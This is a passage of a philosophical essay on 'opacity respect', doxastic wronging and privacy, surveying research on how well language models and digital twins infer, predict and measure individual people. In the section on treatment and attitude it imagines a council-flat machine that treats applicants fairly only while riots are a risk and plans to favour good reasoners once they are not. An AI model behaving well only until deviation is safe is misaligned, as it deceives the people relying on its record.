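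The difference between outweighing and excluding matters most when the other reasons are strong. If equality merely weighed heavily against treating people according to their abilities, a large enough difference in ability could still justify unequal treatment, and so could a reliable enough estimate of a smaller one. The more an observer knew about people, the more often it would have good reason to treat them unequally. If respect excludes these differences from consideration, it doesn't matter how large they are or how accurately the observer measures them.

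But exclusion has limits. For example, the daughter should stop washing up if the curtains catch fire. Bennett doubts that respect has absolute priority, and he leaves open whether withholding the drug from an offender could ever have consequences so awful that the state must give it. He argues that giving it would involve a moral loss even then.

He also compares respect to tact. A tactful person often knows the embarrassing fact, or could easily find it out, and she shows tact by judging when to inquire and when to let what she knows affect how she treats someone. The comparison is helpful because it shows that people routinely combine knowledge with restraint. But tact often works by using the knowledge. A man who knows that his colleague has just failed her driving test steers the conversation away from cars. If he knows that she follows arguments slowly, he may quietly leave the difficult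 part out of his explanation so that she won't feel stupid. This is tactful, and perhaps kind, but it falls short of Carter's stricter requirement because her level of ability has determined what he tells her.

### A test for not using

Neither Carter nor Bennett puts the duty not to use in mathematical form. One way to do so, which goes beyond anything they wrote, is to require that treatment stay the same when only capacity changes. Let c be a person's level of agential capacity, t the threshold, and z everything else that may count in deciding how to treat her. If T(c, z) is the treatment she gets, then for every z:

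T(c, z) = T(c′, z) whenever c and c′ are both at or above t.

Suppose the threshold is 0.5, and Nora, whose capacity is 0.9, and Idris, whose capacity is 0.6, apply for the same market stall. Nora has waited 40 days and Idris 60. If the council gives the stall to whoever has waited longer, Idris gets it, and he would still get it if his capacity were 0.51 or 0.99. The council treats the two applicants differently but passes the test, because the difference comes from their waiting times.

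Now suppose the council awards one point for each day of waiting and adds 100 times the applicant's capacity. Nora has 40 + 90 = 130 points and Idris has 60 + 60 = 120, so Nora gets the stall. If Idris's capacity were 0.9, he would have 150 points and would get it. The council therefore fails. It would also fail if it added capacity without multiplying it by 100, giving Nora 40.9 points and Idris 60.6. Idris would win, as he does on waiting time alone, but capacity would still decide between two people who had waited equally long.

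The test doesn't restrict how the council treats an applicant whose capacity is 0.4. The council might, for example, offer them a partner to help run the stall. It needs to know only whether each person's capacity reaches 0.5.

The test depends on having the right list of things that may count. Suppose the council keeps no record of capacity but gives the stall to whoever makes the fewest mistakes on a twelve-page form. If Idris planned and checked his work better, he would make fewer mistakes. Whether this violates the duty depends on whether mistakes on the form may count, which the formula can't settle. If stallholders have to complete similar forms every week, the mistakes seem relevant. If the council chose the form because it separates good reasoners from poor ones, it is using capacity indirectly.

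Disclosure is easier to classify. If the council posts everyone's capacity score on a noticeboard, Nora's neighbours learn that hers is 0.9 and Idris's learn that his is 0.6. Although the council might claim to treat them alike by publishing everyone's score, what it tells the neighbours about Idris depends on his capacity, and they may treat him differently because of it. It seems fair to count the disclosure as part of how the council treats him, so the duty not to disclose is largely contained in the duty not to use.

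An official who knows both scores can pass the test as easily as one who knows neither. He can even pass it while privately thinking Idris is a bit of a fool. If Idris has a complaint about that private opinion too, then not using what one knows is only part of respecting someone.

### Can a belief wrong someone?

Basu and Schroeder (2018) argue in *Doxastic Wronging* that people can wrong each other by what they believe. The wrong must be done to a particular person, and it must lie in the belief itself, because of its content, rather than in how the believer came to hold it or what she did afterwards.

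Basu and Schroeder's main example is a man who has struggled with alcohol for years and has been sober for eight months. At a reception, a guest spills wine on his sleeve. He is proud of not drinking, but when he gets home his wife smells the wine, and he can see from her eyes that she thinks he has started again. He understands why she would think so, but it still hurts. Suppose she apologises for not asking him first, or for letting the thought show, but goes on believing it. They think neither apology would be enough, because he wants her to apologise for the belief.

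Many philosophers reply that we can't help what we believe. This is also why Carter qualified his own duty. Basu and Schroeder think people have more freedom over their beliefs than that. Someone ambushed in the street with proof that Taylor Swift has a dog named Taylor Swift needn't form any belief about it if they don't care. People also demand more evidence for conclusions they would rather avoid, as tobacco companies did about smoking and cancer. If this is right, Carter may have conceded too much. The clerk who saw the scores by accident could still decline to form a belief about how well the man reasons.

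The wife's belief is false, but an official's belief about Idris might be true and well supported. Basu and Schroeder recognise that it is puzzling how such a belief could wrong someone, since we don't usually wrong people by doing what we have adequate justification for doing. A man who breaks a lunch appointment because his father is dying, for example, may apologise, but he doesn't owe an apology. They answer that the standards for rational belief depend partly on morality, so a belief that wrongs someone may not be fully justified. They compare this with the view that whether someone knows something can depend on what is at stake for her. If high stakes mean that a believer needs more evidence, then the wife needed more than the smell of wine. But an observer with a great deal of evidence could meet the higher standard, so this argument is weakest against the observers that know the most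 about people.

In *There is no such thing as doxastic wrongdoing*, Enoch and Spectre accept that people often take offence at beliefs and expect apologies for them, but argue that a belief wrongs someone only because something else does, such as the way the believer gathered the evidence. On their view, a clerk who opens the file to satisfy her curiosity may wrong the man by doing so, while a clerk whose file fell open does nothing wrong merely by believing what she saw. This supports a duty not to look. Basu and Schroeder's view instead supports a duty not to reach certain conclusions, since they hold that the wife's belief would need an apology however carefully she had investigated.

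Ma and Valton (2023), in *Toward an Ethics of AI Belief*, extend the question to machines. They count a state as a belief if it disposes a system to reason and act as though something were true, and they think little would change if such states were called "belief-like" instead. Their example is COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely defendants are to offend again. It gave a score of 8 to Brisha Borden, a Black woman whose record consisted of four juvenile misdemeanours, and a score of 3 to Vernon Prater, a White man who had committed two armed robberies and attempted a third. One author finds it very intuitive that the score itself wronged Borden. The other doesn't share that intuition for a case in which nobody ever acted on the score or made it known. They say that most, if not all, arguments for doxastic wronging rest on intuitions like these. The example also involves racial bias,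 which gives Borden a complaint that Idris wouldn't have if his score were accurate.

A program like this usually holds probabilities. Critics of doxastic wronging have objected that if probabilities can wrong people just as beliefs can, almost any honest estimate about a person may wrong her. Quanbeck, in *Belief, blame, and inquiry* (2023), replies that believing something closes the inquiry, whereas adjusting a probability doesn't. The wife who thinks it 70 per cent likely that her husband has been drinking hasn't reached a verdict, and she can still ask him. On this view, an observer that never went beyond probabilities would wrong nobody by its estimates, however unflattering they were.

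### Predicting someone instead of believing her

Marušić and White's *How Can Beliefs Wrong?* (2018) comes close to the opposite conclusion. Suppose a remorseful partner promises never to betray you again. You could believe him, distrust him, or consider his character and circumstances and conclude that there is a 60 per cent chance that he will keep his word. Marušić and White say that this prediction rules out believing him, because you are relying on the facts alone. On their account, your beliefs wrong someone if they fall short of the regard that person can legitimately expect, which includes how that person figures in your reasoning. They don't think that every failure to believe someone wrongs him. But where a partner can expect trust, a careful estimate may be the wrong response, even if it is accurate and you are ready to revise it.

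Their longest example is a scene from the film *The Talented Mr. Ripley*, which they take from the philosopher Miranda Fricker. In Ripley's room, Marge finds a ring she gave her missing fiancé, and she takes it to his father, Herbert Greenleaf, as evidence of foul play. He dismisses her suspicion as female intuition. Fricker thinks he does her an injustice by giving her less credibility than the evidence supports. Marušić and White think the main wrong is that he treats her suspicion as a symptom to explain and never addresses her reason for it, which is that the ring was in Ripley's room.

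This makes the duty not to use what one knows apply to thought as well as conduct. An official may know that Idris's capacity is 0.6. If Idris complains that the allocation of stalls was unfair, the official has to consider whether it was, rather than just reflect that someone at 0.6 would probably think so. The earlier test wouldn't detect a failure to do this, because the official could still give Idris the same form letter as Nora.

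Sometimes it is right to explain a person's opinion instead of answering it. Marušić and White imagine a scientist who believes that he has good replies to the criticisms of his research programme, but who probably believes this only because he can't admit that his life's work has failed. They allow that it may be proper to dismiss his replies for that reason, though this isn't the same as answering them. It would be hard to say in advance which people deserve this treatment, and an observer that could explain everybody's opinions would always be able to respond this way.

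Kornblith's *Against Strawsonian Epistemology* (2022) criticises the general approach, which treats beliefs about what people tell us or promise us as different in kind from beliefs drawn from perception or inference. Treating them alike has an obvious appeal. If a friend gets train times wrong on about four occasions in ten, a traveller who ignores this will miss trains. Marušić and White reply with Tyler Burge's idea that a listener may accept what a rational person tells him unless he has special reasons for doubt. This default would be of little use to a superintelligence, which would have detailed reasons to doubt nearly everyone. But it could doubt what a person told it and still respond to her reasons. Greenleaf could likewise have thought Marge a poor judge of character and still asked Ripley about the ring.

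### The unseen watcher

A retired man does the crossword in his garden every morning. From her attic, a neighbour times him and notes how often he gives up. She never tells anyone, she is as friendly to him as before, and he never finds out. She has kept the duties not to use or disclose what she learns, but most people would think that she wrongs him. His ignorance doesn't obviously excuse her, because people can suffer wrongs they never discover. Marušić and White mention Nagel's example of betrayal, which harms the person betrayed whether or not he learns of it.

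According to a familiar argument in the philosophy of privacy, the watcher wrongs the man through her effect on his choices. He decides how to behave on the assumption that he is alone, and she has made this assumption false and let him keep relying on it. This supports a duty not to look, but only at people who don't know that someone is looking. If she put up a notice saying that she could see into the garden, he could take the crossword indoors. A superintelligence that told everyone it could estimate how well they reasoned wouldn't deceive anybody in this way. But if it could do so wherever they went, they couldn't avoid it as he could by going indoors.

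Theorists of privacy disagree about when someone loses it. Suppose a postman puts a patient's letter from a memory clinic through the wrong door, and it lies sealed on a neighbour's shelf for a week. On one view, the patient loses some privacy as soon as the neighbour could read the letter. On another, she loses none until he opens it. On a third, she loses privacy when she can no longer decide who reads it. The first and third views differ if she had asked the neighbour to collect her post, because he could then read the letter just as easily, but by her choice.

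*A Taxonomy of Privacy Constructs for Privacy-Sensitive Robotics* (2017) attributes the control view to the philosopher Adam Moore, who defines privacy as control over access to oneself and to information about oneself. On his definition, a person keeps her privacy as long as she can control that access, even if others gain it, so she loses none by telling a friend about her diagnosis. *The control over personal data* (2015) says the control view displaced an older concern with intrusion into someone's space. It also cites the philosopher James Rachels, who connected control over information with the ability to have different relationships with different people.

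These views give an observer different duties. If privacy disappears once information is within reach, then a superintelligence that could read people would reduce their privacy merely by existing nearby, and no restraint would fix this. If privacy disappears only when someone gains access, its duty is not to look, and being able to look does no harm by itself. Control theories support a duty not to look without permission and a duty not to disclose more than the person has agreed to. Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, which *A Taxonomy of Privacy Constructs* also describes, replaces individual permission with the norms of each setting. A patient expects the clinic to know how well her memory works and to tell her doctor, but not her landlord, so the clinic may look but still has a duty not to disclose what it learns outside those norms.

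None of these theories covers quite the same ground as opacity respect. Idris might speak at every council meeting, and anyone could estimate from his speeches how well he reasons. He chose to make the speeches public, so it is hard to see what privacy he loses when someone makes that estimate. Carter would still forbid the council to use it in allocating stalls.

### If only a machine looks

The argument that a program can't invade privacy, because privacy is lost only when another person gains access, is plausible for a mail filter that keeps only a count of suspicious attachments. Such a filter can process a million letters without anybody knowing what is in them. The argument is much less plausible for a system that understands the letters, remembers them, and decides which of their writers should get a loan.

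*Improving Privacy Protection in the area of Behavioural Targeting* (2025), which concerns advertising based on records of people's online activity, notes that many people dislike organisations processing large amounts of information about them even when no human looks at it. It calls the fear or discomfort from a perceived loss of control a subjective harm. This discomfort doesn't prove that the processing wrongs anyone, since people can be uneasy about harmless things. But control theories of privacy explain it easily, because a person can lose control of information to a machine as well as to a clerk.

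The same work quotes a 1972 UNESCO report, which warned that computerised information about a person could support "a secret judgement from which there can be no appeal". The information might be wrong, out of date or irrelevant, but people would think the result objective because it came from a computer. This complaint is about use, and it would apply even if no human had read any of the file. It also complicates the duty not to disclose. A person can't contest a judgement she doesn't know about, so an observer that has used an estimate of her abilities may owe her an account of it, even though she might find it humiliating and the observer should keep the estimate from her neighbours. If the observer never lets the estimate affect how it treats her, she has no decision to appeal against, and it has less reason to tell her.

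## How completely could a machine know a person?

A machine could know a person well in one way and badly in another. It might infer the age, income or anxiety of Idris, who applied for the market stall, from his emails. It might predict his choices, such as whether he would accept a pitch beside the car park. It might measure his agential capacities and score him 0.6 and Nora 0.9. Or it might run a model of him detailed enough to reproduce something like his thinking about situations he has never faced. Someone who says a superintelligence would make people fully legible could mean any of these.

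Opacity respect concerns the measurement of agential capacities. A machine that knows Idris's age and guesses right about the car park may have intruded on his privacy, but it hasn't learned how far above the threshold he is, so Carter wouldn't ask it to disregard anything. Conversely, the professor who ranked his student fifteenth out of twenty had measured her capacities but couldn't have predicted a single sentence of her next essay.

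Measuring people is often easier than predicting them, because a measurement can average over many occasions. Suppose Nora makes a sound decision 80 per cent of the time and Idris 70 per cent, and nobody can tell in advance which decisions will be bad. An observer who watched each of them make 100 decisions would expect to count about 80 sound ones for Nora and 70 for Idris. Chance typically moves each count by four or five, so the observer would rank the two correctly about 95 per cent of the time. It still couldn't tell whether Idris's next decision would be a bad one.

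Most experiments have tested how well machines infer traits or predict answers and choices. Even if machines do these things badly, people's capacities might still be easy to measure.

### Traits and lives

*Beyond Memorization* (2023) first showed what language models, the systems behind chatbots, could infer about people from ordinary writing. Models guessed the location, income, sex and other attributes of real users of the discussion site Reddit from their posts. A model's best guess was right up to 85 per cent of the time, and its top three guesses included the right answer up to 95 per cent of the time. The models cost about a hundredth as much as human investigators would and worked 240 times faster. Anonymising the text first did not protect users effectively, probably because people reveal so much indirectly. For example, a complaint about the queue at a particular tram stop can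 reveal roughly where the writer lives.

None of these attributes is an agential capacity, and knowing them doesn't tell an observer how someone's life will go. In *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (2020), 160 teams used data collected from a child's birth to age nine to predict six outcomes for the child and family when the child was fifteen. The data came from a long-running American study then called Fragile Families. Even the best predictions weren't very accurate, and they were only slightly better than those of a simple benchmark model with four variables.

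In *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds*, Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) tested whether the organisers' six outcomes were unusually difficult to predict. They used the same study to predict 484 outcomes, training up to 15,160 models for each. They scored the predictions by R², which is 1 for a perfect prediction and 0 for one no better than guessing the average for everybody. The median was 0.03, and for 31 per cent of the outcomes the chosen model did no better than the average. The most predictable outcomes included the teenager's height (0.62) and whether the main caregiver was married to the child's other parent (0.63). For outcomes that concerned only the teenager, the median was 0.02. Regressions on a single variable did nearly as well as the elaborate models.

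The researchers point out that larger data sets and newer methods might do better, and a Dutch competition had both. *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) describes how 147 researchers tried to predict which residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child between 2021 and 2023. They could use a survey of about 1,400 people, and some could also use government registers covering about 6 million. The competition scored models by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of people who had a child that a model finds with the share of its positive predictions that are right. The best model scored 0.76 on the survey and 0.59 on the registers. Births were rarer in the register data, which makes a high F1 harder to get, but the register model did no better when the two were compared on the same people.

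Unlike the registers, the survey asked people whether and when they intended to have children. Their answers predicted this outcome better than decades of records about them did, and a model that used only those answers scored 0.64, higher than most of the entries.

Sivak and colleagues also estimated the best score any prediction could achieve. They simulated conception, miscarriage and contraceptive failure as chance events, and found that even a model with all other relevant information would score only about 0.86 to 0.94 on the survey. An observer could know a couple perfectly and still not know in which month they will conceive. How a life turns out depends on luck and other people, so the difficulty of predicting it is weak evidence that the person is hard to read.

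### Answering as someone else would

Language models allowed a more direct test of whether a machine can answer questions as a particular person would. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, had an AI interviewer talk with 1,052 American adults for about two hours each about their life stories and opinions. A language model then received each transcript and answered survey questions as that person. In the 2024 version, the simulations matched participants' answers 85 per cent as accurately as the participants matched their own answers two weeks later. The team has since rerun the work with a current model, Claude Opus 5.5, and compared several sources of information. On 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a standard American survey of attitudes and circumstances, the share of answers that matched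 was as follows.

| Basis for the answer | Share matching |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| The sample's most common answer, given for everyone | 59.3% |
| Simulation from demographic facts | 60.4% |
| Simulation from the interview | 69.4% |
| Simulation from the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The participant's own answer two weeks later | 79.5% |

Participants matched their own earlier answers only 79.5 per cent of the time, so that is a more sensible target than 100. Giving everyone the most common answer reaches 59.3 per cent. The combined simulation closed about two-thirds of the gap between these figures, while demographic facts closed almost none of it. The interview simulations still matched 67.1 per cent of answers after the researchers deleted a random 80 per cent of each transcript. The combined simulations' estimates of personality questionnaire scores correlated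 at 0.86 with participants' actual scores, compared with 0.95 when participants retook the questionnaire.

The simulations were much worse at predicting behaviour with money at stake. The participants had played five economic games in which they decided, for example, how much of a sum to share with a stranger. On a scale from 0 to 1, the combined simulations were off by 0.29 on average, compared with 0.27 for simulations based on demographic facts and 0.28 for guessing the sample's average choice. The interviews helped the model a good deal in predicting what people would say, but did not measurably improve its predictions of how generous they would be.

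Other researchers call simulations of particular people digital twins. *Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025) presented a data set for building them, with answers from more than 2,000 Americans to over 500 questions, and its first results looked promising. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) then reported 19 new studies, covering 164 outcomes, that put the same questions to the same people and their twins. Accuracy measured how close a twin's answer was to the person's, so a twin that answered 6 on a seven-point scale when the person answered 5 scored 0.833. The twins averaged 0.748, compared with 0.746 for simulations given only demographic facts, 0.734 for simulations given no information about the person, and 0.629 for random answers.

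The correlation between people's answers and their twins' answers was about 0.20, compared with 0.145 for the simulations from demographic facts. Accuracy and correlation measure different things. Suppose two women rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4 out of 7. Simulations that put both at 3 are a point off each time and can't tell the women apart. Twins that put them at 3 and 5 are equally far off but get the order right. Opacity respect is about people's relative standing, so correlation matters more here. Peng and colleagues found higher correlations than usual on questions about cognitive skills, where an egalitarian might have hoped for lower ones.

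Peng and colleagues' findings may already be partly out of date. They reported that a twin's answers were closer to those of a simulation with no personal information than to those of the person it represented. Park and colleagues reproduced this with simulations built from demographic facts, but their combined simulations agreed with the real person 73 per cent of the time and with the generic simulation 64 per cent of the time. Better models and better information probably helped, but the two teams also asked different sorts of questions. Park and colleagues tested mainly attitudes and circumstances, after removing questions that overlapped with the interview, while Peng and colleagues used many new tasks that the twins' designers had not prepared them for.

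### Accurate about groups, wrong about people

A simulation can be accurate about a population without being accurate about its individual members. Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* that if a perfect set of simulated answers were shuffled at random among the people they represent, every average would stay the same, but the answers would no longer be matched to the right people.

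They tested this with 12 experiments from the Twin-2K-500 data, each of which compared two versions of a task. For each person, they took the difference between the person's answer and the average answer to that version, did the same for the twin, and correlated the two:

ρ = Corr(Y − E[Y | T], Ŷ − E[Ŷ | T])

Here Y is the person's answer, Ŷ is the twin's, and T is the version of the task they saw. Subtracting the averages removes the version's effect on everybody and leaves the differences in who answers unusually high or low. The median correlation was 0.028.

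One of the 12 experiments tested framing, the tendency to judge the same facts differently when they are worded differently. For example, people reliably prefer an operation that 90 in 100 patients survive to one in which 10 in 100 die. The effect was 0.76 standard deviations among humans and 0.94 among the twins, so the twins reproduced a well-known human weakness, but the correlation was 0.003. In another experiment the correlation was 0.26, the highest of the 12, but the twins' average effect went in the opposite direction from the humans'. These twins came from GPT-4.1-mini, a fairly small model from 2025. When Wang and colleagues tried newer models on questions about political parties, some results improved, but not reliably.

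Simulating groups doesn't require interviews or records of individuals. In *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026), a model small enough to run on a laptop used neither, and got the direction of differences between groups on opinion surveys right 84.3 per cent of the time.

Knowledge of groups is much less of a threat to opacity. A government could use it to simplify a form that many people find confusing, without estimating how well any particular citizen reasons. It becomes a threat when an official treats someone as a typical member of his group, as the twins did when they relied on demographic facts. If the official used the group's average to estimate that person's judgment, that would fail Carter's requirement, and the estimate would probably also be inaccurate.

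### Predicting choices without understanding them

Centaur is a language model trained to predict individual people's choices. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) describe how they further trained an existing model, Llama 3.1 70B, on 10.7 million choices that 60,092 people had made in 160 psychological experiments. They held back a tenth of the participants and measured the probability the model gave to each choice those people made. The typical probability, converted from the logarithms they report, was about 64 per cent for Centaur, 57 per cent for specialist models that psychologists had designed for particular tasks, and 56 per cent for Llama without the extra training. Centaur did better than the specialist models in all but one experiment.

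Centaur also made good predictions on tasks outside its training. The team had trained it on an experiment in which people choose spaceships to look for treasure, and it still predicted choices well in a version with magic carpets. It predicted answers to logical reasoning problems better than plain Llama did, although the team had excluded logical reasoning from the training data.

Centaur's critics doubt that its predictions have much to do with thinking. When Centaur predicts a choice, its input includes the person's earlier choices in that experiment, and people repeat themselves. Someone who has pressed the left button nine times will probably press it again, whatever the instructions were. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) describes the strong form of this objection, which holds that the history of choices contains everything useful and a model could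 ignore the instructions and the outcomes. Two earlier teams had tested this by removing or altering the instructions, but each covered only four experiments, so the objection has some support but isn't settled. *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* (2025) argues that Centaur's fundamental limitation is in understanding instructions. The psychologist Jeffery Bowers and his colleagues ran their own tests and found that Centaur's short-term memory and reaction times differed considerably from people's, according to the University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*.

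*Not Even Wrong* (2025) grants that Centaur may be a very good predictor, but argues that it is on the way to a unified model of behaviour without cognition, since it proposes no mechanism by which people think. This is a serious objection for someone who wants a theory of the mind, but the lack of a mechanism might be welcome for opacity respect. A machine that predicted Idris's choices this way could help him find a pitch he liked without containing any figure for his judgment.

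But anyone with a good enough predictor of Idris could get his score without ever testing him, by giving the predictor a thousand reasoning problems and counting how many it predicted he would solve. Anyone able to predict a person's choices in detail could therefore also measure her capacities, even if nobody had done so yet. Centaur isn't close to predicting individuals this well. When Peng and colleagues built digital twins on it, the twins performed worse than those they had built on GPT models.

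### Measuring agential capacities

None of these studies set out to measure how well particular people reason, plan and govern themselves. The nearest evidence is what Peng and colleagues call hyper-rationality. Their digital twins had the person's answers to 85 questions testing cognitive abilities, but still tended to answer factual questions perfectly and to choose more rationally than the person did. Park and colleagues found the same fault in economic games. Their simulated players stayed too close to the choices that earned the most money, and neither interviews nor surveys corrected this. So testing the predictor instead of the person would currently give nearly everyone too high a score.

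Machines may still be good at judging ability. A chess coach may find it hard to play convincingly like a beginner, yet know after ten games how good the beginner is. Language models might similarly be poor at imitating a weak argument in someone's style but able to notice that her argument is weak. Park and colleagues' results with personality questionnaires also suggest that stable, general characteristics are easier to estimate than particular choices. Cantrell and colleagues found some support for this in their data, where composite scales were somewhat more predictable than single answers.

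The greater difficulty is that nobody knows what the right score is. An observer can check a prediction that Nora will refuse a job by waiting to see whether she does, but no such event would show whether her judgment is 0.9. Although logic problems have correct answers, planning a life doesn't, so if Nora gives up a well-paid job to keep bees, the observer has to decide whether she has planned badly or wants something else, and may get this wrong for years without being corrected. Agential capacities also include several abilities, and there is no agreed way to combine traits such as a good memory and a short temper into one number.

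This gives an observer reason to be modest about its scores. It is less help to someone who hopes that people will remain opaque, because opacity respect also forbids some imperfect measurements. A rough ranking was enough to raise the problem for the professor. A superintelligence could presumably do at least as well, and it might have data that none of these studies used, such as recordings of brain activity, from which researchers have begun to decode inner speech. It could probably measure how well Idris reasons long before it could predict everything he does, and longer still before it could run a working model of him.

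### Could complete prediction be impossible?

Some philosophers have argued that no amount of data or computing power could make a person completely predictable. Donald MacKay, a British physicist who studied the brain, gave a well-known version of this argument in "On the Logical Indeterminacy of a Free Choice" (1960). He assumes for the sake of argument that brains are as mechanical as clocks. Suppose an observer has a complete description of a woman's brain, works out that she will order tea, and tells her so. If she believes him, her brain changes, because a belief is partly a state of the brain. His description is then out of date, and his prediction may be wrong.

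The observer could try to allow for this by working out a description that would become accurate if she believed it. But it would be inaccurate if she didn't believe it, so she would make no mistake by rejecting it. MacKay concludes that there is no complete description of her immediate future that she would be right to accept and wrong to reject. When she decides, she can't treat the outcome as already fixed, even if her brain is a machine.

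A prediction announced to a crowd can sometimes come true even though the crowd reacts to it, as the economist Herbert Simon showed for elections in 1954. Suppose people are less likely to vote when they expect a high turnout, so that an announced turnout of x produces an actual turnout of 0.9 − 0.5x. If a newspaper predicts 70 per cent, only 55 per cent will vote, but if it predicts 60 per cent, exactly 60 per cent will. But an observer can't correctly announce the choice of a single person who orders coffee whenever he says "tea" and tea whenever he says "coffee".

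MacKay's argument doesn't apply if the observer keeps the prediction from the person. The observer can write "tea" on a card, seal it in an envelope and open it after she has ordered. MacKay accepts that onlookers might predict her choices correctly this way every time.

Michael Scriven, a philosopher of science, tried to show in "An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior" (1965) that a person could defeat a prediction without being told what it was. He imagines someone whose strongest wish is to avoid doing what a predictor expects. The predictor has all the relevant data, all the laws of behaviour and as much computing power as it needs, and nothing seems to prevent the avoider from having the same. The avoider can then work out the prediction for himself and do something else, so the predictor fails even if the avoider's behaviour is completely determined.

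David Lewis and Jane Shelby Richardson replied in "Scriven on Human Unpredictability" (1966) that Scriven's argument assumes, without justification, that the predictor and the avoider can both have enough time to finish their calculations. The predictor has to work through everything that will influence the avoider's choice, including the avoider's own calculation, and the avoider has to work through the predictor's calculation. The time each needs therefore depends on how long the other takes. Suppose, for example, that each needs one hour more than the other spends. If the avoider spends five hours, the predictor needs six. But an avoider who wants to duplicate those six hours of calculation needs seven, and then the predictor needs eight. Either of them could have enough time to beat the other, but they can't both have enough.

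So Scriven's avoider escapes prediction only if he can out-calculate the predictor, which a person facing a superintelligence plainly can't do. He would in effect have to work out the prediction for himself. Someone with an equally powerful system working for her might do better. A person could also easily become unpredictable by letting a coin toss decide what she does, and the observer could then know only the odds.

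None of these escapes would make her much more opaque. She can make a prediction that she will drink tea false by ordering coffee, but if an observer tells her that her judgment scores 0.6, she can't make this false by resolving to have better judgment that afternoon. She could lower the score by making deliberate mistakes, though a careful observer might notice. Deciding what to drink by coin toss doesn't conceal how well she reasons about anything else. The arguments from MacKay and Scriven limit what an observer can truthfully tell people about their own next choices, but the observer can still silently form a fairly accurate opinion of how able those people are.

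### When the model might be a person

An observer might still have a reason not to know people as completely as it could. The philosopher Nick Bostrom describes one in *Superintelligence* (2014) under the name "mind crime". A superintelligence that wanted to understand human psychology might run very detailed simulations of human minds and study how they react to various situations. If the simulations were detailed enough, they might be conscious. The system might create enormous numbers of them, make many of them suffer in its experiments, and delete them once it had learned what it wanted, without anyone outside seeing it.

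The worry depends on the view that a mind could exist in a computer, so that a process that did everything Idris's brain does when he thinks would itself think and feel. Many philosophers accept this view, while others hold that consciousness requires a living body or some particular physical process. The worry matters even if we are unsure who is right, because a superintelligence would need to be very sure that the second group was right before it ran a million copies of Idris.

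How often an observer would face this problem depends on how much it can predict without copying anyone. Results so far are encouraging. In Park and colleagues' study, a set of decision trees, a simple statistical method based on a series of yes-or-no splits, learned from other participants' answers and matched 72.6 per cent of survey answers, about the same share as the best simulation from Claude Opus 5.5. Decision trees also won the Dutch competition to predict births. A decision tree is clearly not a copy of the person it predicts. If the critics of Centaur are right, it too predicts behaviour without reproducing the thinking behind it.

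Such methods may not be enough when the observer wants to know what Idris would do in a situation unlike any that he or others have met. A working model might then be the only way to find out. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI risk, suggested in a 2008 essay, "Nonperson Predicates", that a careful system would need to test whether such a model would itself be a person. The test could wrongly flag harmless programs as possible people, as long as it never cleared a program that was one. The system could then run only the models that passed. Nobody has such a test for complex models, because people disagree about what makes something conscious. A test that cleared only very simple programs would be easy to design, and it might be adequate for an observer that wanted to know roughly how well people reason.

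Concern about mind crime would therefore stop an observer from running a working model of Idris, but not from ranking him against Nora. A faithful copy of Idris would reason and plan as well as he does, so it would be above any threshold that he is above, and the observer would have to respect it too. The observer would have examined Idris's thinking in detail to build the copy, and it would be doing to the copy, far more thoroughly, what Carter thinks it shouldn't do to Idris.

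## Could an observer who already knows everything still hold back?

A vending machine charges everyone the same for a bar of chocolate, however well or badly they reason. This isn't respect, because the machine has no knowledge of its customers that it could refrain from using. A superintelligence that charged everyone the same price would know a great deal about each buyer. Whether its restraint could count as respect depends partly on whether a machine can show respect at all.

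### Treatment and attitude

Carter treats respect as an attitude of whoever is acting, so their reasons matter as well as their actions. Others could accept a reliable pattern of treatment as enough. Lingle, for example, thinks respectful treatment doesn't require real regard, and a machine might be very good at such treatment.

Suppose two machines allocate council flats strictly by waiting time. The first gives applicants' capacities no weight. The second has worked out that tenants would riot if they caught it favouring good reasoners, and it will start doing so once riots are no longer a danger. After ten years their records may be identical, but it would be odd to say that the second machine respects anybody. So a good record isn't enough. A *reliable* pattern of treatment also has to hold in circumstances that haven't arisen yet, and the second machine's pattern doesn't. If we ask for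 treatment that would stay the same even if changing it became safe and advantageous, we are already asking for most of what Carter means by refusing to count a reason.

The remaining question is whether the machine feels anything. Carter can hardly require that it does, because the observer he cares most about is the state, and a tax office has no feelings. When a tax office respects people's opacity, it leaves their abilities out of its reasons for decisions. One could say the same of a machine that has information about someone's capacities and could use it to decide differently, but doesn't. The vending machine doesn't fit this description because it has no such information.

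Susienka raises a different objection in *Bearing the Moral Weight*. She writes about judges, doctors and fellow citizens, whose roles give them duties to the people they decide about. A defendant who may go to prison for life deserves a decision from someone who appreciates what that would mean for his particular life and who tells him the outcome. Susienka calls this bearing the moral weight, and she thinks that Darwall's recognition respect requires it. She would object to handing such decisions to a machine even if the machine were right and human experts agreed with it, so her objection differs from the familiar one that nobody answers for a machine's mistakes. She adds that people who hand these decisions over also degrade themselves, because they give up responsibility for their own society.

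If Susienka is right, a superintelligence can't give people everything that respect involves. But opacity respect is less demanding. It requires a decision-maker to leave out certain information, which doesn't take the understanding of the stakes that Susienka expects of a judge. A machine could leave out Idris's score of 0.6 even if it didn't grasp what a market stall means to him. Her argument is therefore a reason not to let machines sentence people, but it doesn't show that a machine couldn't treat them as opaque.

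### Forgetting and not using

As Bennett points out, nobody can choose to stop knowing something. Persson and Savulescu (2022) build on this in *The Impossibility of a Moral Right to Privacy*, arguing that acquiring information isn't an action but something that happens to a person, much as an emotion does. Suppose a woman turns a corner and finds a man lying naked in the street. She learns what he looks like before she can decide anything. If she goes on staring, that is an action, and it may well wrong him. One might object that a longer look simply gives her more information, but they answer that the amount is irrelevant and that the staring changes her from innocent to guilty. On their view, people can have rights against certain ways of getting information and certain uses of it, but not against anyone's having it.

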